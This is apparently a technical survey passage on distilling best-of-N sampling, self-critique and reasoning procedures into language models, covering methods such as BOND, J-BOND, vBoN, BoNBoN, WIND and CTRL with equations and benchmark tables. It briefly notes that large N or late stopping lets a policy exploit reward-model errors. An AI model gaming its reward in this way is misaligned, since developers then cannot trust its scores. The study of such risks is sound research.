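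*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that context distillation can, in theory, do no better than the prompted model, and that KL-based training may reduce diversity. The first objection applies to training on any fixed target. The second seems less convincing, because the forward KL divergence penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher would write. If the distilled model's answers are less varied, it is more likely because the prompt had already narrowed the teacher's answers.

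The first stage of Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a sequence of prompts to produce training data. A helpful but not yet harmless model answers a prompt designed to elicit harmful content. The developers then ask the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it, up to four times. Each training example pairs the original prompt with a revised answer. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the model that wrote the first drafts, but also less helpful. Unlike best-of-N, which can multiply an answer's probability by at most $N$, revision can produce an answer that the model would almost never have written in one go.

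Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, trains a model to recall safety rules and apply them without having them in its prompt. During data collection, a reasoning model has the relevant rules in its prompt and works through them before answering. A second model with access to the rules filters the results. The developers then delete the rules from the prompt and fine-tune on the reasoning and the answer together. They follow this with reinforcement learning. In their ablations, models with safety data only in the fine-tuning stage did better than models with none, and models with safety data in both stages did best.

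### Removing the reasoning as well

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran four inference-time procedures on Llama-2-70B-chat, then fine-tuned the same model on only the prompts and final answers, leaving out the intermediate text. They filtered the answers for consistency instead of using human labels. To be kept, an answer had to win a majority vote over repeated runs or stay the same after an irrelevant change to the input, such as swapping the order of two texts being compared.

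| Procedure | Task | Plain model | With procedure | Distilled | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Rewrite the question without bias, then answer | Trivia with misleading opinions | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
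| Score on several criteria, then merge | Agreeing with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Reason step by step | GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

The "before" token counts are for the procedure. The plain GSM8K result comes from a prompt with eight example questions and answers, without reasoning.

In three of the five rows, the distilled model beats the procedure it learned from. The filter explains part of this, because a majority vote over several runs gives better training data than a single run. On the last-letter task, training on unfiltered answers gave 87.5% instead of 98.0%. Practice on a narrow task also helps. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the plain model on its own majority answers, without rephrasing, its score rose from 30.0% to 69.5%. The coin-flip result is better evidence for distillation itself, since the same control reached only 54.5% there,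 slightly below the plain model.

Mistakes in the training answers cannot explain the failure on GSM8K, since 56.8% of those answers were correct. A likelier reason is that step-by-step reasoning lets a model build each calculation on results it has already written down, while a model that answers immediately must do all the calculations internally. Rewriting a biased question or scoring an essay may depend less on written steps, because the model can learn to recognise the result that the intermediate text would have led to. Yu and colleagues say only that maths needs a very different kind of reasoning, and leave open which procedures a model can absorb.

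Later results suggest that a model can omit much of its reasoning if it still writes out some steps. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that training a student on a separate teacher's quick responses, instead of the teacher's long reasoning, made the student's responses 27 times shorter and reduced accuracy by 4.6%.

### Learning from the student's own answers

By 2026, much of the work on this problem had changed who writes the training text. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student answers the prompt itself. A second copy of the model, the teacher, has extra material $c$ in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. At every position in the student's answer $y$, it computes how likely each next token would be given the extra material, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those:

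$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The student practises on text that it actually produces, which addresses exposure bias. The divergence is now the reverse one, so the student can concentrate on one good way of answering without covering them all. Afterwards, as *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, developers keep only the student.

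The extra material in the teacher's prompt determines which older method this approach updates. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) describes an on-policy form of context distillation, in which the prompt contains optimized instructions or records of earlier solutions. When the prompt contains the correct solution, the method resembles STaR's use of hints, except that the student writes the training text without seeing the hint. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) notes that researchers have found no single choice of context that is always best.

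*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to long reasoning in Qwen3-4B, an open model that can answer with or without a long reasoning trace. The teacher's prompt contained some or all of a trace that had led to a correct answer, while the student saw only the question. Before this training, the model scored 94% on GSM8K with long reasoning, using about 2,300 tokens per problem, and 86% without it, using about 260. After training with the full trace in the teacher's prompt, the student scored about 92% using roughly an eighth as many tokens as long reasoning.

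This result is compatible with the earlier GSM8K failure. Llama-2's distilled answers averaged 18 tokens, whereas the Qwen student still wrote solutions a few hundred tokens long and already scored 86% before training. The result shows that this model can largely do without the long preliminary reasoning on school maths, but not that it can do without all working.

On graph colouring, where neighbouring points in a network must get different colours, full removal failed again. The student's accuracy fell from 29% to 12%, compared with 92% for long reasoning. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that the model cannot fully absorb the reasoning for this task. But a model they trained with ordinary fine-tuning to give only the solution reached 88.7% on graphs like those in training. It scored 11.4% on harder graphs and 0% on GSM8K, where it rambled until it ran out of tokens. The model seems to have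 learned a shortcut that worked only on familiar graphs.

Partial removal went much better, and here the on-policy method had a clear advantage away from the training data. With half of the trace removed:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs like those in training | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Harder graphs | 60.2% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 90.8% |

The student also beat the original model's long reasoning, which solved only 45% of the harder graphs. This seems to conflict with the claim that the teacher sets a ceiling. Kalwar and colleagues credit on-policy practice, but a student that had the same practice without any trace in the teacher's prompt reached only 46.7%, so part of the gain probably comes from the trace. A teacher that starts partway through a successful line of reasoning does better than the same model starting from nothing, and this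 stronger teacher sets the ceiling.

### Alternating a costly procedure with distillation

If a distilled model can serve as the starting point for a better procedure, repeating the cycle might take a model well beyond its original ability. *STaR* names expert iteration as an inspiration. In expert iteration, a fast apprentice imitates a slower expert, and the improved apprentice then becomes part of the next expert. Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, applies the cycle to questions too hard for a person to answer or judge directly.

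In the amplification step, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved model in the next round. In experiments on five algorithmic tasks, a program stood in for the person and broke down the questions. The model learned about as well as one trained on the true answers, but somewhat more slowly.

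The proposal depends on what happens to errors from one round to the next. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, each new answer relies on five of its answers, and nobody notices the mistakes. After one round, nearly 10% of the new answers rest on at least one error, and after another round about 40% do. More generally, let amplification multiply the error rate $e_t$ by a factor $a$, and let imperfect distillation add $d$:

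$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d .$$

If $a$ is below 1, the error rate settles at $d/(1-a)$, which is 4% when $a = 0.5$ and $d = 2\%$. If $a$ is above 1, errors grow until the model is useless. Iterated amplification therefore relies on the person, or redundancy in the sub-questions, to catch mistakes faster than the cycle produces them. The 2018 experiments could not show whether this happens for open-ended questions, because the program's decompositions contained no human mistakes.

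Selection with an exact test is much safer in this respect, because the test rejects wrong answers no matter how many rounds have passed. A learned verifier can accept wrong answers, and it adds another difficulty if it keeps changing while the policy is being trained to imitate its choices.

### When distilling best-of-N failed

Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, ran into that difficulty in robot control. Their policies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a movement. The robot's software generates eight candidate movements, and a learned critic picks the one it predicts is most likely to lead to success. This procedure, called best-of-8, is slow because the model has to refine all eight candidates.

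*FASTER* tested whether training a new policy to imitate the selected movements could avoid the extra computation of generating and comparing several candidates. This policy did substantially worse than the paper's main method, which keeps the selection step but reduces the computation it needs. That method trains a second critic to judge the initial noise, so the original policy refines only the most promising candidate. With a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model, this reduced the time per decision from 566 to 335 milliseconds and matched full best-of-8 on most of the five tasks.

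Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic, which is still learning while the robot practises. The movements it selects therefore keep changing, and the distilled policy has to keep adjusting to them. This is plausible, but they don't report a run with a frozen critic, which would have tested it. Language-model developers usually hold the reward model fixed during distillation, as in *RAFT*, so the result doesn't imply that they will see the same failure. It is more relevant to systems that update the verifier and the policy together. Those systems may not be able to use *FASTER*'s remedy, though, because it relies on an initial noise sample that largely determines the final output, and ordinary language models have no equivalent.

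## Matching the best-of-N distribution with a single sample

Fine-tuning on saved winners uses only the answers that best-of-N selected, so the model learns nothing from the rejected ones. This wastes information, because the formula for $\pi_N$ gives the probability that best-of-N would return any answer, including one the model in training has just generated. The formula requires the reference policy's probability for the answer, which developers can compute from the model, and the answer's reward quantile, which they can estimate.

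Several methods from 2024 build on this idea. They differ mainly in how they estimate the quantile and which divergence they minimise.

### Turning the formula into a reward

Training a model to copy the best-of-N winners minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi)$. Knowing the target distribution also makes it possible to minimise the reverse (or backward) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$, which lets the model concentrate on some of the good answers instead of covering them all.

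The gradient of the reverse divergence has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_N) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_N(y)\big] \;+\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

The second sum equals $\sum_y \nabla\pi(y)$, the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so this part is zero. In the first sum, $\nabla\pi(y)$ equals $\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers. The formula for best-of-N says that $\log\pi_N(y) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + (N-1)\,r_N(y)$, where $r_N(y)$ is the log quantile plus a small correction for repeated answers. Substituting this gives

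$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_N) = -(N-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\left(r_N(y) - \frac{1}{N-1}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)\right].$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the REINFORCE update for the standard RLHF objective. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples an answer and raises or lowers its log-probability in proportion to its reward minus the penalty for drift. Developers can therefore reuse their existing reinforcement learning code and change only the reward.

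In the earlier example with three answers and $N=4$, training starts at the reference policy, so the drift term is initially zero. Subtracting the average leaves a signal of −1.30 for the worst answer, +0.93 for the middle one and +1.86 for the best. A model that copies winners never receives a signal against the worst answer, and sometimes trains on it. With the reverse divergence, every answer the model writes receives a graded signal, and the average update falls to zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_N$.

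### BOND

Sessa and colleagues call their method BOND, short for best-of-N distillation. To estimate an answer's quantile, they draw $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ from the reference policy for the same prompt and count how many score no higher:

$$\hat p_{\le}(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{r(y_i)\le r(y)\}.$$

They leave out the correction for repeated answers because it made little difference. To reduce noise, they use the average return of the other answers in the batch as a baseline and subtract it from each answer's return.

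They also tried replacing the count with a second language model that predicts the quantile from the prompt and the answer. They trained it on only one reference answer per prompt, and it worked about as well as the count in their summarisation test. Reusing the model across training runs could save a good deal of sampling.

The loss in BOND mixes the two divergences, a combination known as the Jeffreys divergence:

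$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_N).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives plain fine-tuning on the winning samples, and $\lambda=1$ gives pure policy gradient. Sessa and colleagues argue that the forward divergence can spread the model's probability too widely, while the reverse divergence can collapse its answers onto a few.

They compared the options on XSum, a dataset of news articles with very short summaries. The policy was a fine-tuned T5 model, and the reward model checked whether the article supported the summary. They trained at $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 and 1, with $N=8$ and 16 reference answers per prompt for estimating the quantiles. Every 500 steps, they used 32 samples to estimate the forward and reverse divergences between the policy and best-of-8. The equal mixture ($\lambda = 0.5$) reduced both divergences and raised the average log quantile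 about as much as the pure reverse divergence did, while the pure forward divergence lagged behind. The pattern was the same at $N=4$ and $N=16$.

### Distilling best-of-2 from a moving anchor

This method works less well when $N$ is large. The target depends on the quantile raised to the power $N-1$, which magnifies any error in the estimate. Suppose an answer's true quantile is 0.9 and the developers compare it with 16 reference answers. They will often count 14 or 15 that score no higher, giving an estimate of 0.875 or 0.9375. The higher estimate makes the answer's target probability 2.8 times as large as the lower one does at $N=16$, and about 44 million times as large at $N=256$. The forward term also needs a best-of-N winner for each prompt, which takes $N$ draws. Finally, too large an $N$ encourages the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

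Sessa and colleagues avoid choosing a large $N$ by repeating best-of-$n$ with a small $n$. Applying best-of-2 ten times, for example, is equivalent to best-of-1,024. They keep a second copy of the model, the *anchor*, which starts as the reference policy. In each round, they train the policy towards the anchor's best-of-$n$ distribution, then update the anchor to match the policy.

An experiment on XSum compared BOND with a moving anchor, updated every 1,000 steps, at $n=2$ and $n=4$ with ordinary BOND at $N=4$, 8 and 16. The ordinary runs levelled off, and did so sooner at smaller $N$. The runs with a moving anchor kept improving, and they reached a given log quantile at essentially the same KL divergence as the ordinary runs. With a moving anchor, developers don't have to fix $N$ in advance, but they do have to decide when to stop training. Stopping too late carries the same risk of reward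 hacking as choosing too large an $N$.

### J-BOND's training loop

J-BOND is the practical version of the algorithm, with $n=2$ and three answers per prompt. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw one answer $y$ from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Take the better of the anchor's two answers and raise the policy's log-probability for it. This is the forward part.
3. Give $y$ a reward of $-\log 16 \approx -2.77$ if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and 0 otherwise. Subtract $\log\pi(y) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y)$ and make a REINFORCE update. This is the reverse part, and the drift penalty has weight 1 because $1/(n-1)=1$.
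4. Optionally, add a further penalty, with weight $\gamma$, for moving away from the anchor.
5. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the policy's weights.

With two anchor answers, a quantile estimate can only be 0, ½ or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the estimate would be nearly useless. The reward instead penalizes answers that score below both anchors. This imitates the log quantile, which penalizes bad answers much more than it rewards excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues saw no gain from adding a separate reward for answers that scored between the two anchors.

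The number 16 comes from matching the log quantile at the median. An answer with quantile $p$ loses to one anchor answer with probability $1-p$, and to both with probability $(1-p)^2$. If the penalty is $\alpha$, the average reward is $\alpha(1-p)^2$. Setting this equal to $\log p$ at $p=\tfrac12$ gives $\alpha/4 = -\log 2$, so $\alpha = -4\log 2 = -\log 16$. The match is good over much of the range:

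| Quantile of the answer | Log quantile | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The main difference is at the bottom, where J-BOND barely distinguishes a poor answer from a terrible one.

The gradual anchor update in step 5 is an exponential moving average. On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared an anchor updated with $\eta = 0.02$ to one that was reset to the policy's weights every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both, but the moving-average anchor kept the policy considerably closer to the reference policy.

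### J-BOND against REINFORCE on Gemma

The main experiments fine-tuned Gemma 2B and 7B for conversation, using a large reward model and an equal mixture of the two divergences. On the 2B model, a faster-moving anchor made the reward rise more quickly. The extra penalty $\gamma$ slowed the policy's drift and could improve the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

On the 7B model, Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on the standard objective. They ran REINFORCE at penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, drawing two answers per prompt and using each as the other's baseline. Its results depended heavily on the penalty strength. J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than any of the four runs, and its divergence grew linearly. This roughly matches the best-of-N formula, in which the divergence added by each perfect round of best-of-2 approaches $\log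 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

They also tested the best checkpoint from each method. In the side-by-side comparisons, Google's Gemini scored the answers against another model's on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
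| GSM8K (school maths) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The side-by-side gains are tiny, and the table has no error bars. The gain on GSM8K is much larger, but since the training prompts were conversational, J-BOND may simply have preserved more of the model's existing maths ability. The comparison doesn't include scores for the reference policy, which would help to settle this.

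A separate experiment on the 7B model varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The mixtures gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than either pure version, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gave the best one. Google also used J-BOND to fine-tune several released Gemma models.

### Variational best-of-N

Amini and colleagues use only the reverse divergence. They call their method variational best-of-N, or vBoN, because variational inference likewise fits a simple distribution to a difficult one by minimising the reverse KL. Their full objective is the average of $\log\pi_N(y)$ over the model's answers plus the entropy of the model, a measure of how spread out its answers are. They also derive a simpler lower bound. If $F(y)$ is the fraction of reference answers that score strictly below $y$, then

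$$\pi_N(y) = \big(F(y)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^N - F(y)^N \;\ge\; N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

because expanding the power gives a sum of positive terms and the right-hand side is just one of them. Taking logarithms and dropping the constant $\log N$ leaves the objective

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log F(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Models trained on the bound performed about as well as those trained on the full objective.

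In both versions, $N$ appears only in the formula, so increasing it requires no extra samples. Before training starts, the developers draw $M$ reference answers for each prompt, usually 200, and use their scores to estimate $F$. During training, the policy writes one answer per prompt, the developers look up its value of $F$, and PPO updates the policy. Amini and colleagues found that the training loop took as long as ordinary PPO, so the extra time is mainly spent on preparation.

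They judged 200 samples to be enough mainly because of a statistical test that compared the reward distribution estimated from $M$ samples with the one estimated from 600. At $M=200$, the test found a difference for only 0.06% of 5,000 prompts. This is weak evidence, because all the samples came from the same model, so the test would rarely find a difference at any $M$. Training runs at $N=10$ are more informative. Their rewards and win rates generally improved with $M$, but $M=32$ was already competitive and took ten minutes of preparation on one GPU.

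Their first task was to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews. They trained about 32 models with each method at different strengths, then checked which were on the Pareto front, where no other model did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The comparison included direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

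| Method | Share of the front for win rate and KL | Share of the front for average reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Actual best-of-N sampling did better than all of these methods. Amini and colleagues plotted its KL divergence using a formula that Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound, so its true advantage may be slightly larger. Plain fine-tuning on best-of-N winners moved too far from the reference policy for the reward it gained, which is consistent with the poor results of the pure forward divergence in BOND.

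The second task was summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at $N=100$. A larger reward model, not used in training, evaluated the summaries. Best-of-N again performed best at every sampling temperature, and vBoN came closest to it overall. vBoN clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, where sampling favours the most likely words, and roughly tied with it at 0.75 and 1.

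The comparison with PPO is not tightly controlled. Amini and colleagues gave PPO a penalty of $\beta=0.05$, which they describe as equivalent to $N=100$, but the rule $\beta = 1/(N-1)$ gives about 0.01. The two methods also use rewards on different scales, so even a corrected $\beta$ wouldn't guarantee that both could move equally far from the reference model. The film-review experiment is better evidence because it compares the methods across a range of KL divergences.

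### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

Gui and colleagues get more out of each batch of $N$ reference answers by keeping the worst as well as the best. If the model matched best-of-N exactly, the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ would be higher for the best answer than for the worst by $N-1$ times the difference in their log quantiles. Quantiles of reference answers are uniform, so the average gap depends only on $N$:

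$$m_N = (N-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}\right).$$

This is 1 for $N=2$ and about 18 for $N=8$. Writing $y_b$ and $y_w$ for the best and worst answers, the BoNBoN loss is

$$-\alpha\log\pi(y_b) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - m_N\right]^2 .$$

The second term depends only on the gap, so on its own it would allow the probabilities of both answers to fall as long as the worst answer's fell further. The first term, ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer, counteracts this. Amini and colleagues followed the recommendation to choose $\alpha$ so that both terms contribute equally.

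The method needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling from the policy during training, but it does need $N$ reference answers per prompt and keeps only two of them. The target gap $m_N$ is also an average, so the loss pulls every pair towards the same gap, even though quality varies widely within some batches and hardly at all within others.

With $N=8$ on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, Gui and colleagues found that BoNBoN achieved high win rates while changing other properties of the answers, such as their length, very little. It did less well in Amini and colleagues' experiment on the Reddit summaries, where BoNBoN and DPO were competitive only at the two lower temperatures. At the higher temperatures, their average rewards fell close to or below those of the reference policy. This experiment used a different model and task and a much larger $N$, so it doesn't refute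 the original result, but it suggests that BoNBoN is sensitive to the setting.

### WIND: distillation as a game

J-BOND has no natural stopping point, but Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-$n$ converges to a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy. A player's payoff is the average log-probability that their policy's answer scores at least as high as the opponent's, minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. At equilibrium, neither player can improve their payoff by changing only their own policy.

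With no penalty, the limit gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answers. With a penalty, reaching an equilibrium requires mixing some of the original reference policy back in each round. In the exact version, the reference policy enters the mixture with exponent $\beta\eta/(1+\beta\eta)$, where $\eta$ is now the step size. J-BOND's penalties are measured only against the moving anchor, so its loss does not keep pulling the policy back to the original reference policy.

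Yang and colleagues then drop the logarithm from the payoff, so that the players compete on the ordinary win rate. They call the solution the win rate dominance policy, hence WIND. At the solution $\pi^\star$,

$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\Pr[y \text{ beats an answer from } \pi^\star]/\beta\big).$$

This resembles the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence, except that the win rate is measured against the policy itself instead of the reference policy.

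Dropping the logarithm makes the quantity much easier to estimate. In each round, the policy writes two answers $y$ and $y'$ to each prompt, and a judge decides which is better. The loss is the squared difference between the new model's output score for $y$ (its value before conversion to a probability) and the target

$$\frac{\phi_t(y) + \beta\eta\,\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \eta\,\hat P(y,y')}{1+\beta\eta} + Z_t(x),$$

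where $\phi_t$ and $\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same scores under the current and reference models, $\hat P$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $Z_t(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. A single comparison is very noisy, but squared error is smallest at the average. If answers like $y$ win 70% of the time, the best prediction for the comparison is 0.7. A logarithm would spoil this, because the average of the logarithm of a noisy estimate is lower than the logarithm of its average.

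The theory only partly supports this shortcut. Yang and colleagues prove that the two games have nearly the same solution when $\beta$ is small, but their bound on the difference grows with the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model. In a toy problem with 20 prompts and 100 possible answers, the solutions were far closer than the bound guarantees. They also prove that the practical algorithm converges, up to errors from the judge and limited data. However, with $\beta=0.1$ and the largest step size the theorem allows, the bound on the distance from the solution halves only about every 70 rounds.

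The WIND experiments ran for three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts per round. They compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, a self-play method that draws more answers per prompt.

| Benchmark | Round | SPPO | J-BOND variant | WIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, scored by GPT-4) | 1 | 8.03 | 7.86 | 7.99 |
| | 3 | 7.91 | 7.78 | 8.20 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
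| | 3 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| | 3 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 79.3 |

WIND improved on all three benchmarks and took less time to run. The J-BOND variant got slightly worse at conversation over the three rounds. The differences are modest, but the trend matters because repeated distillation is worthwhile only if later rounds don't undo earlier gains.

### How close the trained models come to best-of-N

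| Method | What the loss measures | Answers per prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOND | Forward and reverse KL to best-of-N | 16 from the reference policy for quantiles, plus the policy's own | The mixture got close to best-of-N on both divergences |
| J-BOND | The same, to best-of-2 of a moving anchor | 1 from the policy, 2 from the anchor, at each step | Better reward for a given KL than REINFORCE at four settings |
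| vBoN | Reverse KL to best-of-N | 1 from the policy at each step, after 200 reference answers in advance | Closest to real best-of-N in two tasks |
| BoNBoN | Likelihood of the best answer, and its gap to the worst | $N$ from the reference policy, in advance | High win rates with little change in length |
| WIND | Squared error against a win-or-lose target | 2 from the current policy in each round | Kept improving over three rounds |

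Each team found that its own method outperformed the rival it reimplemented. Amini and colleagues found vBoN better than BoNBoN, Sessa and colleagues found J-BOND better than vBoN, and Yang and colleagues found WIND better than J-BOND. The reimplementations weren't always faithful. When Sessa and colleagues ran vBoN on Gemma 7B at five values of $N$ from 4 to 512, they used J-BOND's crude reward, which is based on two anchor answers, instead of estimating quantiles from 200 stored answers. They considered accurate quantiles impractical for millions of prompts. Their test seems fair to the version of vBoN that a large developer could practically run, but not to vBoN at its best. *InfAlign* also compares its method with BOND and BoNBoN.

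Gui et al. and Amini et al. both plotted the win rates of their trained models alongside that of best-of-N. In Amini et al.'s vBoN experiments, which also measured reward, the trained models fell short of best-of-N. In their example of summarizing a Reddit post, the reference policy's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, vBoN's 6.79 and best-of-N's 9.18. One example is weak evidence, but the shortfall resembles the one in *RAFT*, where training recovered just over half of the gain from selection.

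Better estimates of the quantile would close only part of the gap, because the best-of-N distribution is itself very narrow when $N$ is large. Half of the answers from best-of-1,024 come from the top 0.07% of reference answers. Adding the forward divergence helps a policy cover that region, but it can't widen the target distribution. Sessa and colleagues warn that the reverse divergence can cause collapse, but their experiments track rewards and divergences without measuring how varied the answers are, which developers would need to know if they plan to draw several answers from the distilled model.

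The gap may also depend on whether the model being trained can represent the target. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* studies this in a simplified theoretical setting where models generate strings of bits. It compares fine-tuning on good answers with best-of-N using a learned reward model. Under the assumption that the models being trained can represent the ideal solution, fine-tuning does better, because its rate of learning depends more favourably on the length of the answer. When that assumption fails, which method does better depends on how it fails.

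## Changing the reward to suit the selection step

Distillation prepares a policy to answer once. Developers who have enough compute to keep the selection step want a policy whose best answer out of $N$ is as good as possible, even if its typical answer is worse. Balashankar and colleagues train for this by changing only the reward, keeping the same reinforcement learning algorithm and penalty for drift.

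### The inference-time win rate

The *inference-time win rate* compares what users would see, so both policies first go through the procedure $T$:

$$W^T(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \Pr[\,y \text{ beats } z\,], \qquad y \sim T(\pi),\; z \sim T(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with ties counting half. For the chatbot that draws 16 answers, the new model enters the best of its 16 and the reference model enters the best of its own 16. Training maximises

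$$W^T(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The penalty applies to the raw policy $\pi$, not to the selected answers $T(\pi)$. If it applied to $T(\pi)$, one could treat $T(\pi)$ as the unknown policy and solve the standard problem. Balashankar and colleagues also want the model to stay useful for tasks without this procedure. They prove that, for a simple class of models, the penalty has the same effect as training on the original example answers and the reward together.

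By this measure, selection gives a distilled policy no extra advantage. If a policy matches best-of-4 perfectly, its best-of-16 is equivalent to the reference policy's best-of-64. Its odds against the reference policy's best-of-16 are therefore 64 to 16, so it wins 80% of the time, the same as when each model answers once. Another policy, equally far from the reference policy, might do better.

### A matching reward for every procedure

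Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any procedure there is some reward for which the standard RLHF objective yields the best policy. The proof takes one line. Call the best policy $\pi^T$ and define

$$\mathcal{R}(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^T(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

The solution to the standard objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal{R}(y)/\beta}$, which is $\pi^T(y)$. The reward therefore exists, but computing it this way requires already having the policy that training is supposed to find.

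Differentiating the objective gives a more informative description:

$$\pi^T(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal{R}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{R}(y) = \frac{\partial W^T(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\partial \pi(y)}\bigg|_{\pi=\pi^T}.$$

An answer's reward is how fast the inference-time win rate rises as the policy gives that answer more probability. Without an inference-time procedure, this is the answer's calibrated reward. IPO, a 2023 method that trains directly on preference pairs, has the same target.

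Under best-of-16, making a mediocre answer more likely helps little, because one of the other 15 samples will usually beat it. The benefit depends on how good the other samples are, and so on the policy. The adjusted reward therefore depends on the policy it is used to train.

A developer could in principle alternate between the two equations, updating the policy and then the reward. But each reward update involves summing over every answer the model could write, and Balashankar and colleagues have no general guarantee that alternating reaches the best policy.

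### Calibrate, transform, train

Their practical algorithm fixes the form of the reward before training starts. They call it calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning, or CTRL:

1. For each training prompt, draw $K$ answers from the reference policy and store their scores.
2. When the policy writes an answer during training, compute the fraction of the $K$ stored scores that it beats, counting ties as half. This estimates its calibrated reward $u$.
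3. Apply a fixed increasing function $\Phi$ and use $\Phi(u)$ as the reward.
4. Update the policy with PPO and the usual KL penalty.

The experiments used $K = 100$. Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration took about 29% of total training time. Each prompt needed 100 forward passes through the model before training. Training then ran for the equivalent of 80 epochs (passes through the data), each requiring about three forward passes per prompt.

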